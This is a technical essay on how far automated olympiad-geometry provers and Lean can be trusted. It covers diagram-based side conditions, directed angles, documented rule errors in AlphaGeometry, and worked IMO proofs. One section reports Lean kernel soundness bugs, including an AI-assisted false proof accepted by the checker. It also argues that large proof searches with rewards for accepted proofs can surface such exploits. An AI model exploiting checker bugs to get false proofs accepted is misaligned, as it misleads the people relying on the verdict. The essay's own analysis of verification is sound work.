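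This protection depends on the drawing being a fair example of the problem. AlphaGeometry 2's drawing program imposes the goal along with the given facts, so if someone gave it the false theorem, it would look for a figure in which AB = AC. In an isosceles triangle the two bisectors are the same line, and P can be any point on it. If P is close to A, AP is shorter than PB, so the `lessthan` check succeeds and the side-side-angle rule yields AB = AC. Nothing obvious in the published description prevents the engine from "proving" a false theorem this way, although a check that the two bisectors are different lines would stop it. Chervonyi and colleagues report no such case. The danger is small for correctly translated IMO problems, since their theorems are true, but a faulty translation can turn a true theorem into a false one. Drawing a second figure without imposing the goal would be an easy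 safeguard.

### One drawing, several arrangements

*LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a geometry library for Lean, objects that natural-language proofs and most formal geometry systems, including AlphaGeometry, consider only one case. A Lean proof must cover every arrangement of the points that the statement allows. The paper illustrates this with two circles, with centres O₁ and O₂, that meet at K and B. A line through B meets the first circle again at A and the second at C, and the theorem is that triangles KO₁O₂ and KAC are similar. B can lie between A and C, or A and C can lie on the same side of B, and the usual textbook proof treats these as different cases.

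The engine's proof may cover all of these figures even though it draws only one, because directed angles were designed for this purpose. *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) uses the definition from the full-angle method, in which a full angle, or directed angle, is an ordered pair of lines. Two full angles are equal if a single rotation makes the lines of one parallel to the lines of the other. The definition doesn't use rays or sides of a line, so it doesn't change when one point slides past another. *Theorem Discovery Amongst Cyclic Polygons* (2024) describes full angles as "largely impervious to changes in the diagram".

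The altitude theorem is a simple test. In the earlier drawing, A was at (1, 2) and all the angles of the triangle were acute. Moving A down to (1, 1) makes the angle at A obtuse and puts the feet of the altitudes at E = (0.4, 1.2) and F = (2, 2), both beyond A. A proof with ordinary angles has to change, because the four points on the circle now come in a different order. In the acute figure, the angle AFE equals the angle at C because B, F, E and C form a quadrilateral inscribed in a circle, so its opposite angles add up to 180°. In the obtuse figure, the two angles are equal because they stand on the same chord BE. The engine's proof doesn't need to change. Its formula d(EF) = d(AB) + d(AC) − d(BC) gives 45° + 161.6° − 0°, or 26.6° modulo 180°, which matches the new line EF's slope of 1/2. The triangles still run in opposite directions, so the orientation check gives the same result.

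Directed angles also prove the theorem about the two circles without cases:

1. The angle from AK to AB equals the angle from the tangent at K to KB. This is the limiting case of the theorem about angles on a chord.
2. Turn both of the last two lines through 90°. The tangent becomes parallel to O₁K, and KB becomes parallel to O₁O₂.
3. B is on the line AC, so the angle from AK to AC equals the angle from O₁K to O₁O₂.
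4. The same argument on the second circle shows that the angle from CK to CA equals the angle from O₂K to O₂O₁. Two angles match, so the triangles are similar.

None of these steps depends on whether B lies between A and C. We can check this with circles centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) that meet at K = (0, 4) and B = (0, −4). If the line through B is horizontal, B lies between A and C, and triangle KAC has sides of 10, 10 and 12. If the line has slope 2, A and C lie on the same side of B, and the triangle has sides of about 4.47, 4.47 and 5.37. Both triangles are similar to KO₁O₂, whose sides are 5, 5 and 6.

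The example shows why a proof that uses ordinary angles needs several cases, but it doesn't show that an engine that uses directed angles would miss a case. In the appendix of the same paper, Song and colleagues print AlphaGeometry's 44-step proof of an IMO problem from 2000 and call it "logically sound" but hard to follow.

A problem can also specify how its points are arranged. *Euclean* (2026), a system that translates geometry problems into Lean, states these details as explicit conditions. For example, if a problem places D on the segment BC, the Lean statement requires D to lie strictly between B and C. A proof then only has to cover figures that meet this condition.

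### From one drawing to a whole family of figures

The best defence of diagram checks comes from the algebraic provers. It is that a proof found in one figure usually establishes the theorem for a whole family of figures, even those where some of the proof's side conditions fail. The argument has three premises.

The first premise is that the given facts and the goal are polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points. For instance, BE is perpendicular to AC exactly when

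(x_E − x_B)(x_C − x_A) + (y_E − y_B)(y_C − y_A) = 0

Equal directed angles, equal lengths, points on a line and points on a circle all have equations of this kind.

The second premise is that diagram checks are strict, so they still hold after a small enough movement of the points. Distinct points stay distinct, a triangle keeps its orientation, and the shorter of two lengths stays shorter. If the engine's rules are correct, its certificate therefore proves the goal for every figure close enough to the drawing.

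The third premise is a fact about polynomials. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many zeros, so a polynomial that is zero on an interval, however short, is zero everywhere. Something similar holds for figures. The solutions of a set of polynomial equations form one or more pieces called irreducible components, which cannot be split into smaller solution sets. For example, the equation xy = 0 has two components, the lines x = 0 and y = 0. A polynomial that is zero on an open region of an irreducible component is zero on the whole component. The drawing also has to avoid special points, such as those where two components cross, but a random drawing almost certainly will.

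Together, the premises imply that the theorem holds on the whole component that contains the drawing. In the altitude problem, let B = (0, 0), C = (4, 0) and A = (x, y). The coordinates of E and F are then fractions built from x and y, so all the ordinary figures belong to one component. If lengths count as negative when a foot lies beyond A, both AE · AC and AF · AB equal x² − 4x + y². This is 1 for the acute triangle with A = (1, 2) and −2 for the obtuse one with A = (1, 1). Proving that the products are equal for triangles close to the first is therefore enough to prove that they are equal for the second.

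The side conditions are therefore often stronger than the theorem requires. *LeanGeo*'s statement of the two-circle theorem requires that A and B be different points. If the line touches the first circle at B, then A = B and a proof that uses the direction of AB fails. But the theorem's conclusion still holds with the coordinates above, because triangle KAC has sides of 8, 8 and 9.6, which is the right shape. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) notes that the conditions produced by Wu's method are likewise sufficient but not always necessary, and gives an example in which the theorem still holds in the excluded case.

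This is a good argument, but it supports only the strict checks. Reading an equation off the drawing, such as three points lying on a line, would be much more serious, because a small movement of the points normally makes the equation false. A step that relied on it would therefore fail even in neighbouring figures. The argument also assumes that the rules and the program are correct. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), AlphaGeometry's engine has no formal proof of soundness. Such a proof would have to include something like this argument or restrict each theorem to figures that satisfy all its diagram checks.

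Algebraic provers list the conditions under which a theorem holds. *GeoGebra Tools with Proof Capabilities* (2016) describes a prover inside GeoGebra, a popular program for drawing geometric figures. For one theorem about a circle, the prover found 13 possible sets of conditions, chose one with a simple geometric meaning, and reported in under half a second that the statement was "GENERALLY TRUE". The chosen conditions were that A differs from B and that A, B and C do not lie on one line, so a reader knows which figures the result covers. A `noverlap` or `sameclock` in an engine certificate records only what was true in one drawing, and the reader still has to work out whether the problem guarantees it.

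### Where the argument stops

Some problems have several components, and a statement can hold on one and fail on another. *Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (2014) applies Wu's method to each component separately. If the final remainder is zero on all of them, the statement is a theorem, subject to the usual non-degeneracy conditions. If it is zero on only some, the paper calls the statement "partially true".

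For example, in Napoleon's theorem, equilateral triangles are built outwards on the three sides of a triangle ABC, and their centres form another equilateral triangle. If the new triangles are described only as having three equal sides, each can point outwards or inwards, and the theorem is false when some point outwards and others inwards. If ABC is itself equilateral and just one of the new triangles points inwards, the centres form a triangle with sides in the ratio 1 : 1 : √3. The components here differ in orientation. A proof found in the outward figure relies on the new triangles all having the same orientation, so it doesn't apply to the mixed figures. It still applies when all three point inwards, because reversing the orientation of ABC turns the outward triangles into inward ones that still share an orientation.

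The isosceles fallacy has the same structure. When its given facts are written as polynomial equations, the solution set has one component that contains ordinary triangles and another in which AB = AC and P can be anywhere on the line of symmetry. A diagram drawn to satisfy the goal belongs to the second component, so the resulting proof would hold only for isosceles triangles.

#### The incentre and the excentres

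A triangle's incentre is the centre of the circle inside it that touches all three sides. Its three excentres are the centres of the circles outside it that each touch one side and the extensions of the other two. All four centres lie on bisectors at the corners, but an excentre lies on the outer bisector at two of them. Directed angles do not distinguish an inner bisector from an outer one. As Sicca and colleagues explain, the definitions of incentre and excentre give the engine exactly the same facts, and only the numerical drawing differs.

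For equations about points, lines and angles, the incentre and the excentres lie on the same component. Put B at (0, 0) and C at (4, 0) again, but this time choose the centre I freely and work out A from it. Reflecting BC in the line BI gives the line BA, reflecting it in CI gives the line CA, and A is where those two lines meet. If I is at (2, 1), then A is at (2, 8/3) and I is the incentre. If I is at (2, 4), then A is at (2, −8/3), below BC, and I is the excentre opposite A. The same fractions in the coordinates of I give the coordinates of A in both cases, so both figures belong to the same component.

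Any polynomial equation that holds for incentres must therefore hold for excentres too. For example, let the line AI meet the circle through A, B and C again at P. Olympiad proofs often use the fact that PI = PB when I is the incentre. In the two figures just described, P is at (2, −1.5) and (2, 1.5) respectively, and PI = PB = 2.5 in both.

Adding lengths changes this. Let the circle around I touch the line AB at T. For the incentre,

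2 · AT = AB + AC − BC

If the incircle of triangle ABC touches AB at T, then 2AT = AB + AC − BC. In the triangle with AB = 8, AC = 5 and BC = 7, this gives AT = 3. The excircle opposite A touches the line AB at a distance of 10 from A, so using that point as T makes the left-hand side 20 while the right-hand side is still 6. A length is a square root, and the formula for the excentre has the opposite sign in front of BC. Stating the equation with polynomials requires an extra unknown for each length, and in the enlarged system incentres and excentres lie on different components.

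AlphaGeometry 2 works with sums of lengths, so it can matter which centre appears in the drawing. If the problem is about the incentre and the drawing shows the incentre, there is no difficulty, since all triangles with their incentres lie on one component of the enlarged system. But a drawing program that receives only the bisector conditions could draw an excentre instead. *Automatically Building Diagrams for Olympiad Geometry Problems* (2020) describes a program that AlphaGeometry 2's drawing method resembles. That program uses "root selectors", instructions that specify which of several solutions to draw.

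#### Order, ordinary angles and collapsed figures

The polynomial argument transfers only equations. In the altitude problem, "E lies between A and C" is true when A is at (1, 2) and false when A is at (1, 1), although both figures belong to the same component. Whether a point is inside a triangle, or whether one side is longer than another, can also vary within a component.

Whether two ordinary angles are equal can depend on how the points are arranged. If X and Y lie on a circle through A and B, the directed angles AXB and AYB are equal wherever the points are. A contest problem may instead ask for equal ordinary angles, which holds if X and Y are on the same side of AB. On opposite sides, the angles might be 60° and 120°. To get from the engine's result to the contest statement, a proof has to show that the given facts force one arrangement, or else treat both. *Theorem Discovery Amongst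 Cyclic Polygons* uses ordinary angles and finds that general theorems then need a complicated set of side conditions. A human grader may not notice a missing case. *MechGeo* (2026), another system for proving geometry in Lean, warns that readers interpret a problem through its intended diagram and may overlook other figures that the formal assumptions allow.

An engine could prove facts about order instead of reading them off the diagram. In an appendix, Chervonyi and colleagues list several pages of rules for this. Under one rule, if B is between A and C, and X is not on their line, then the triangles XAB, XBC and XAC all have the same orientation. Another rule is that the incentre, unlike an excentre, lies inside the triangle. AlphaGeometry 2 does not include these rules, so it relies on the drawing for the order of points and the orientation of triangles.

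Collapsed figures are the remaining problem. In the altitude problem, E is on the line AC and BE is perpendicular to AC. This implies that BE is perpendicular to CE only if A and C are different points. If they are the same point, both given equations become 0 = 0, so E can be anywhere and the conclusion is usually false. A definition in *Computer-assisted proofs of "Kariya's theorem" with computer algebra* (2023) shows how provers handle this. A conclusion "follows strictly" if its polynomial is zero at every solution of the given equations. The paper describes that as too strict because of collapsed cases, and keeps only those components of the solution set on which the freely chosen coordinates satisfy no extra equation among themselves. A = C is such an equation, so the prover ignores the component where it holds.

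This matches what mathematicians normally mean by a theorem about triangles. It is less satisfactory if the problem allows a special case, such as a right angle at C in the altitude problem, because a proof then strictly has to cover that case too. The polynomial argument can often supply the missing case, but the engine certificate doesn't contain that argument.

### Numerical tolerance

Diagram checks use approximate coordinates, so the program needs a tolerance for error. AlphaGeometry 2 sets a threshold for the total error of a drawing. It also penalizes crowded points, which helps with the side conditions because a drawing is easier to read reliably when its points are well separated.

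For strict checks, small errors are rarely a problem. The orientation of a triangle is the sign of a number computed from its coordinates. For AEF in the original altitude drawing, that number is about −0.12, so an error in the ninth decimal place won't change the sign. But if a triangle is almost flat, the number is close to zero and the computed sign might be wrong. The program could avoid this risk by rejecting such drawings or by calculating a guaranteed bound on the error. Using exact fractions would remove the risk when the coordinates can be written that way.

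Equations need more care, because approximate calculation cannot prove that two quantities are exactly equal. A numerical comparison is still a useful filter, since a false equation will usually fail it and a true one will pass if the tolerance is sensible. It would be dangerous only if the engine accepted an equation just because the numbers agreed.

Numerical instability does occur in practice. Chervonyi and colleagues built a separate step checker to test complete proofs written by their language models. It loads a step's premises into a fresh copy of DDAR, allows only the rule the step cites, and accepts the step if DDAR derives the conclusion and the conclusion also holds in the drawing. One of its error categories, "Numerical error", covers cases where DDAR fails because of numerical instability. The checker then rejects a step that might have been correct, which is safer than accepting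 a false one. The category confirms that DDAR's calculations are not exact, but it doesn't show that instability has ever led DDAR to accept a false step.

The random numbers used to construct a drawing can also influence the numerical checks and change the proof, as Sicca and colleagues found. Their program therefore records the starting value of its random number generator, so that a run can be repeated with the same drawing. Testing whether a side condition depends on the drawing requires a different starting value.

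### Has a proof failed for this reason?

Duan and colleagues report that one of the 25 proofs the first AlphaGeometry's developers announced for their 30-problem test set is wrong, and they credit the system with 24. A wrong proof may fail even in its own drawing, and not only in other figures, because a faulty rule or a missing step can spoil it in every figure.

There appears to be no known case of an engine of this kind producing a proof that is valid in its own drawing but wrong in another figure the problem allows. Song and colleagues, who raise the single-case objection most directly, illustrate it with the two-circle theorem rather than a failed proof. The lack of known failures would be stronger evidence after a systematic search, which wouldn't be difficult to run on AlphaGeometry 2's proofs. They list their `sameclock`, `noverlap` and `lessthan` conditions, so a short program could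 draw a few hundred different figures for each problem, without imposing the goal, and report every condition that held in some figures but not in others. A geometer would then need to examine only the proofs that use those conditions.

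## How does the engines' trusted base compare with Lean's?

Other parts of a geometry engine besides the drawing also have to work correctly. The table compares what must be correct for each of three verdicts to be reliable: a symbolic engine's report that it has derived the goal, Lean's acceptance of a proof, and a full mark from a human grader.

| What has to be right | Symbolic engine | Lean | Human grading |
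|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | The translation into the engine's language | The translation into Lean | The grader's reading of the original |
| Rules of reasoning | Every geometric rule, with all its side conditions | Lean's logic and any axioms the proof uses | The grader's knowledge of geometry |
| Code that applies the rules | The rule search, including its hard-coded parts | The kernel | None |
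| Calculation | The elimination code | The kernel's arithmetic, plus the compiler if the proof uses compiled evaluation | The grader's algebra |
| Auxiliary points | The code that makes sure each new point exists | Nothing extra, because the proof has to show that the point exists | The grader's attention |
| Figure | The figure generator and the diagram checks | Nothing | The grader's alertness to other arrangements |
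| Written proof | The traceback, for anyone who relies on the certificate | Nothing extra, because the kernel checks the finished proof | Nothing extra, because the grader reads the proof itself |
| Running the check | The compiler and the computer | The compiler, the computer and a build that nobody has tampered with | A careful and impartial grader |

The first AlphaGeometry kept most of its rules in a text file, where a geometer could read them without reading the program. To make DDAR2 faster, Chervonyi and colleagues wrote the search for each essential rule directly into the code and used algebra to handle parallel and perpendicular lines. DDAR2 has fewer rules as a result, but they are harder to inspect, and more depends on the elimination code. If that code gave two different angles the same normal form, the engine would wrongly conclude that four points lie on a circle.

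An engine succeeds as soon as the goal appears among the derived facts, before the traceback writes out a proof. A bug in the traceback can therefore produce a faulty proof of a goal that the engine derived correctly.

Lean can also accept proofs that rest on assumptions its kernel has not checked. A file containing `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, still compiles with a warning, and a user can declare any statement to be an axiom. `native_decide`, a faster alternative to `decide`, compiles a claim to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, so the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The command `#print axioms` lists these assumptions, and the sample Lean proofs in *Seed-Prover* end with it. A proof is kernel-checked if the kernel accepts it and the list contains only Lean's standard axioms.

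### Errors that outsiders have found in the geometry engines

Outsiders know the most about the first AlphaGeometry because its code is public. Sicca and colleagues spent much of their work on Newclid untangling that code, which is 16,000 lines long. They found that besides the rules in the text file and the algebra, the program used hard-coded facts to make deductions. They call these facts intrinsic rules, and one example is that perpendicular lines form an angle of 90°. The original paper doesn't mention these rules, although their results appear in its proofs. The code also had no list of the facts that the algebra turned into equations, and no reason was given for some steps in the written proofs.

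The documented rules needed repairs too. Newclid's *Rules* lists the 43 that came from AlphaGeometry and notes that three of them originally lacked a condition to exclude collapsed figures. One of these, a rule about parallelograms, says that if M is the midpoint of AB, AC is parallel to BD, and AD is parallel to BC, then M is also the midpoint of CD. This is correct unless all the points lie on one line. Suppose A, M and B are at 0, 1 and 2 on a number line, and C and D are at 3 and 5. If the engine counts a line as parallel to itself, all the premises hold, but the midpoint of CD is at 4, not at M. Newclid's version requires that A, B and D not lie on one line.

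Newclid also changed five rules on congruent and similar triangles whose orientation checks had been hidden. It split each into one rule for triangles with the same orientation and one for mirror images.

Not every reported error was real. In July 2025 a user of the Lean community's chat forum started a thread called *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025) and listed two rules as wrong. One was the rule about the base angles of an isosceles triangle OAB, for which the user offered a correction:

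original: d(AB) − d(OA) = d(OB) − d(AB)

corrected: d(OA) − d(AB) = d(AB) − d(OB)

These are the same equation with the signs reversed. They would differ only if a pair of letters stood for a direction along the line, from the first letter to the second, but in AlphaGeometry it stands for the whole line. The user soon admitted misreading the predicate, but still objected that AlphaGeometry takes orientations from a drawing.

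Sicca and colleagues found a more serious problem in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 2 from the 2009 IMO. The proof adds a point D where two circles meet. Two circles generally meet at two points, and the program picked one at random without recording which. With the other point, step 11 of the proof is false for directed angles, and step 15 is false under any definition of an angle. A reader who draws the figure from the published text therefore has an even chance of picking the point for which the proof fails. Since a prover may choose its auxiliary points freely, adding a clause that specifies which intersection is D would remove the ambiguity.

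The wrong proof that Duan and colleagues reported is for Problem 1 from the 2020 IMO. Its ninth step uses two equalities between angles, which amount to:

angle from PO to AM = angle from NO to NM

angle from DO to AZ = angle from NO to NE

The step concludes that the two angles on the left are equal. This follows only if NM and NE are the same line, and the proof never shows that M, N and E are collinear.

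If the conclusion held in the drawing, the three points were collinear there, so a numerical test would not have exposed the gap. Either the engine used the collinearity without deriving it, in which case its verdict was unjustified, or it derived the collinearity and lost it in the traceback, in which case only the certificate was faulty. Duan and colleagues suspect implementation mistakes but don't trace the bug. They conclude that people need to check such proofs by hand, and they had an IMO gold medallist check their own engine's proofs for the same test set.

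There is also an unresolved disagreement about Problem 6 from the 2008 IMO, which concerns the point where two circles' common external tangents meet. Sicca and colleagues argue that AlphaGeometry's language cannot distinguish external tangents, which leave both circles on the same side, from internal ones, which pass between them. Any proof would then also apply to the wrong intersections, where the theorem is false. But AlphaGeometry 2, Seed-Geometry and Duan and colleagues' engine have all since been reported to solve the problem. These claims may be compatible, because an orientation check can tell the two kinds of tangent apart, and Seed-Geometry has a built-in action for constructing the required point. This proof would still be a useful starting point for an audit of these engines.

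All the confirmed errors are in the first AlphaGeometry, partly because outsiders have had much less opportunity to examine the newer engines, DDAR2 and Seed-Geometry. The promised public version of DDAR2 is in Python, whereas the developers' fast version does its elimination in C++. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry paper links to a project page but doesn't set out the engine's rules, so an outsider would need the source code to audit them.

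Reimplementations provide some indirect evidence that the engines' rules are sound. Without auxiliary points, DDAR2, Newclid and Duan and colleagues' engine each solve 15 of the 30 problems in the first AlphaGeometry's test set, and AlphaGeometry's own engine solves 14. An engine with a badly unsound rule would probably solve suspiciously many problems, and none of these does. But the four engines could share a mistaken rule, because they follow the same design and Newclid began as AlphaGeometry's code.

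Duan and colleagues' system also solved the 2024 and 2025 contest problems, each in under 20 seconds. This is further evidence that the theorems are true, though nobody doubted them, and it shows that an engine of this type can prove them without DeepMind's or ByteDance's code. It doesn't check the proofs those two companies submitted.

### The program that finds the proof also approves it

In both geometry systems, the engine that finds a proof also determines whether it is valid. According to *Seed-Prover*, a problem counts as proven once a proposed construction lets the engine reach the goal. By contrast, a language model writes ByteDance's Lean proofs, which must then pass a separate kernel.

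A separate checker helps because it can be slow and simple. An engine that searches for proofs has to be fast, so its programmers use hashing, shared data structures and optimized elimination, any of which can contain unnoticed bugs. With a separate checker, a wrong proof gets through only if a bug in the search coincides with a bug in the checker.

AlphaGeometry 2's developers came close to this with a step checker for their models' proofs, described in an appendix. For each step, the checker gives a new copy of DDAR only the step's premises and the rule it cites, then checks whether the conclusion holds in the diagram. It also rejects any step that cites a theorem, earlier step or point that doesn't exist.

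The step checker could catch some errors that the full engine would miss. In step 9 of the 2020 proof, for example, a new copy of DDAR would have the two angle equalities but not the collinearity of M, N and E, so it could not derive the conclusion. The checker would catch the error whether it came from the deduction or from the traceback.

But the checker is only partly independent, because it uses DDAR to check DDAR's kind of proof. If a rule lacks a side condition or the elimination code has a mistake, the checker's copy has the same flaw. The numerical test also uses a diagram from the same figure generator. The appendix describes the checker only as a test of proofs written by language models. It doesn't report running it on the engine's own certificates, which would have been an easy extra safeguard.

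A checker could be more independent if the certificate recorded, for each algebraic step, which equations the engine combined and what it multiplied each one by. The checker could then multiply and add the equations itself and compare the result with the step's conclusion, without repeating the elimination. This takes a few lines of code and can use exact arithmetic.

A checker that allowed only whole-number multiples of angle equations would also catch improper halving, such as the move from 2b = 2d to b = d when the unknowns are directions. The geometric rules would take more work, because someone would have to rewrite each one from its proof instead of copying it from the engine.

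### How a large search could magnify a rare bug

The engine gets many chances to reach the goal. For a single search tree, Chervonyi and colleagues found that the best settings were 32 proposals per attempt, a depth of four, and a beam of 128 attempts kept at each level. The first level has 32 engine runs. The search keeps all 32 attempts, so the second level has 32 × 32 = 1,024 runs. After that it keeps only 128 attempts per level, so the third and fourth levels have 128 × 32 = 4,096 runs each. The total is 9,248 runs, or somewhat fewer if the model repeats proposals.

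A tree with a beam of 512 and the same number of proposals would make about 33,800 runs, and the full system searches several trees at once.

An error too rare to notice in ordinary testing can still matter in a large search. As an illustration, suppose a bug gave each run a one in 10,000 chance of reaching the goal through an invalid step. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 9,248 runs would be about 60%. At one in a million per run, it would be about 0.9%. Real runs are far from independent because they share the same original figure. A faulty rule may never be used if it matches nothing in that figure, but it may produce a false success on the first run if it does.

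If the engine has a bug, the search could also make an invalid proof more likely in other ways. All the trees stop at the first success, and an invalid shortcut may need fewer auxiliary points than a real proof, so the search may find it first. The trees share facts about the original figure, so a fact derived wrongly in one run could spread to the others. The engine also produces the theorems and proofs used to train the model. If some of those proofs used a faulty rule, the model would learn to suggest points that make the rule apply.

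The design limits the damage the model can do. The model only proposes points and never writes a deduction, so it can't make the engine accept a bad argument. But a point with too many conditions can contain a hidden assumption. Suppose the goal is to show that the intersection of two lines lies on a circle, and the model proposes a point that is on both lines and on the circle. The point exists in the drawing because the theorem is true, but the engine would be assuming what it has to prove. Chervonyi and colleagues' example proposal avoids this problem by using only two conditions, since two lines or circles are normally enough to fix a point.

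An engine that also tests each conclusion numerically in the figure will reject most invalid deductions, because most of them lead to false conclusions. The faulty parallelogram rule, for instance, would fail the test with C and D at 3 and 5. But with C and D at −1 and 3, M is halfway between them, so the rule's conclusion would pass the test, and the engine would count it as proved even though it doesn't follow from the premises.

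An IMO figure contains many true facts that are hard to prove, and the goal is one of them. Numerical testing therefore protects well against false theorems but much less well against bad proofs of true ones, which are the main risk at a contest.

Search pressure is a smaller concern for the 2024 contest proof than for a benchmark score such as 42 out of 50. AlphaGeometry 2 added only one point to the contest diagram, so the proof didn't need a deep search, and it was short enough for a person to read. On the benchmark, the system had thousands of attempts at each hard problem, and a reader may see only the total.

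### Soundness bugs in Lean

Lean's kernel had several soundness bugs of its own in the summer of 2026. The release notes for version 4.32.1, published on 22 July, describe one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean, 2026). Lean can run user-written programs, called metaprograms, while it processes a file. A malicious metaprogram could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where malicious programs already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool the Lean project recommends for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

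A worse bug followed within a week. The kernel failed to check certain recursively defined types properly, and according to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), people could exploit the bug even when they used comparator. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of how the bug came to light. On 25 July Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour.

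Lean's developers later fixed more kernel bugs. For one of these, they report that nanoda also accepted the bogus proof, but they believe that lean4lean, a third checker, would have rejected it. Independent checkers help, but two programs that implement the same complicated logic can have the same bug.

Lean can give a misleading result without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot in which Lean appears to accept a nonsensical short proof of the theorem. The security company traced the problem to a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and says the kernel was not at fault. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, including those available at the time of both contests.

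These bugs show that Lean's checking isn't infallible, but they are unlikely to affect the contest proofs. The kernel exploits depended on malicious programs or unusual definitions, which an olympiad proof written in good faith wouldn't need. Anyone with the proof files can also rerun them through a repaired kernel and several other checkers. AlphaGeometry's bad step, by contrast, appeared in an ordinary proof that its developers published as a success in January 2024. Duan and colleagues' correction is dated December 2025.

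Search pressure is far greater on Lean than on the geometry engines. For its hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures and allows the equivalent of 64 to 256 proof attempts for each, which could mean 320,000 to 1.28 million attempts on one problem. Its training also rewards it for every proof that Lean accepts. Unlike a geometry model, which can only propose points, Seed-Prover writes the entire proof, so it has many more ways to trigger a bug. Lean therefore needs a stronger checker than a geometry engine does, and the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture shows that AI-assisted work can already get a false proof past Lean's checker.

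## How were the two contest problems translated, proved and graded?

People translated both geometry problems by hand for the engines. Google DeepMind reports that all the 2024 problems were translated manually, and *Seed-Prover* credits human experts with the translations that ByteDance used in 2025. The published solving times start when the engine received the finished translation, and neither group reports how long the translation took.

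### Problem 4 from 2024

The problem starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incentre is I, and its incircle is the circle around I that touches all three sides. Five more points complete the figure:

- X is the point on line BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches the incircle.
- Y is the point on line BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches the incircle.
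- P is the point where line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again.
- K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB.

The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

If a triangle with AB = 13, AC = 14 and BC = 15 has B at (0, 0) and C at (15, 0), then A is at (6.6, 11.2), I at (7, 4), P at (7.5, −5), X at (5, 0) and Y at about (9.29, 0). The angle KIL is about 133.8° and the angle YPX is about 46.2°.

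AlphaGeometry 2's language model added one point, E, on the line BI with angle AEB = 90°. In the example, E is at (9.8, 5.6). Chervonyi and colleagues outline the proof that followed, and with the reasons filled in it goes like this:

1. Triangles ABE and YBI are similar. Both have half of the triangle's angle B at the corner B, and both have a right angle, one at E and the other at I. (I is equally far from AB and from the parallel line through Y, so YI bisects the angle at Y, just as BI bisects the angle at B. The two full angles add up to 180°, so their halves add up to 90°, which leaves 90° for the angle BIY.)
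2. Triangles ALE and IPC are similar. L is the midpoint of the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, so LA = LE. P is equally far from I and C, so PI = PC. The angles ALE and IPC, between the equal sides, are both equal to angle ABC.
3. Ratios from these triangles show that AKI is similar to BPY and that ALI is similar to CPX.
4. Therefore angle AIK = angle BYP, and angle AIL = angle CXP.
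5. The angles AIK and AIL together make up KIL. The angles BYP and CXP are two of the angles of triangle PXY, and the third is YPX. The total is 180°.

Most of the work is in the third step, which the developers describe only as ratio chasing. One way to do it uses another pair of similar triangles, CIY and CAI, which give YI/CI = AI/AC. The first step gives AE/AB = YI/YB, and the second gives AE/AL = CI/PI. Since AB is twice AL and AC is twice AK, these combine into

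YB/PI = 2 · AI/AC = AI/AK

P is also equally far from B and I, so YB/PB = AI/AK. Angles KAI and PBY are both half of angle A, so triangles AKI and BPY are similar. The ratio for triangles ALI and CPX follows from this one because BY/AB and CX/AC both equal the diameter of the incircle divided by the height of A above BC.

The fourth step above differs from the published outline, in which Chervonyi and colleagues print the second equality as angle AIL = angle CPX. These angles can't be equal, because in the example they are 63.4° and 82.9°. The similar triangles the outline uses give angle CXP instead of CPX, and CXP is 63.4°. This looks like a slip in the outline, not evidence of an error in the engine's own proof.

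Google DeepMind gives the solving time as 19 seconds, while Chervonyi and colleagues write "within 30 seconds". The two figures are compatible.

Chervonyi and colleagues also say that a contestant would typically need trigonometry, complex numbers or some other computational method here, and they offer the solution as an example of what their geometry experts consider superhuman creativity. E is certainly a clever choice. But there is a short proof that needs no computation and uses a more natural point, the reflection A′ of A in I:

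1. Reflecting the lines AB and AC in I gives the parallel tangents through Y and X, so those tangents meet at A′.
2. I, K and L are the midpoints of AA′, AC and AB, so IK is parallel to A′C and IL is parallel to A′B. Angle KIL therefore equals angle CA′B.
3. Because A′X is parallel to AC, the points B, P, A′ and X lie on one circle. C, P, A′ and Y lie on another for the same reason.
4. On these circles, angle A′PX equals angle A′BC, and angle YPA′ equals angle A′CB. Together they make up YPX, which is therefore 180° minus angle CA′B.

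*Seed-Prover* classes Problems 1 and 4 of every IMO as the easy ones. The proof with E is still an achievement for a program that can only chase angles and ratios, but contestants didn't need superhuman creativity to solve the problem.

### What "the sum is 180°" means to the engine

With directed angles, 180° and 0° are the same, so the engine cannot state the goal exactly as the contest does. Chervonyi and colleagues do not print the encoded goal in their paper, but in their notation for directions it has to amount to

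d(IL) − d(IK) + d(PX) − d(PY) = 0

This is only an equality of two directed angles, so the first AlphaGeometry could also have expressed it with `eqangle`. The developers nevertheless list the problem among those that needed their new predicates.

The contest problem asks for slightly more than this equation. If the turns from IK to IL and from PY to PX are both counterclockwise, the equation implies that the ordinary angles KIL and YPX add up to a multiple of 180°. Since each angle is between 0° and 180°, their sum must be 180°. But if one turn is counterclockwise and the other clockwise, the same equation implies that the two angles are equal, and their sum need not be 180°.

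This happens when an excentre replaces the incentre. In the example, the excentre opposite B is at (21, 12). If it replaces I and its excircle replaces the incircle, P moves to (7.5, 11.25), X to (45, 0) and Y to about (27.9, 0). The engine's equation still holds, but both angles are now about 12.2°, so the contest's conclusion is false.

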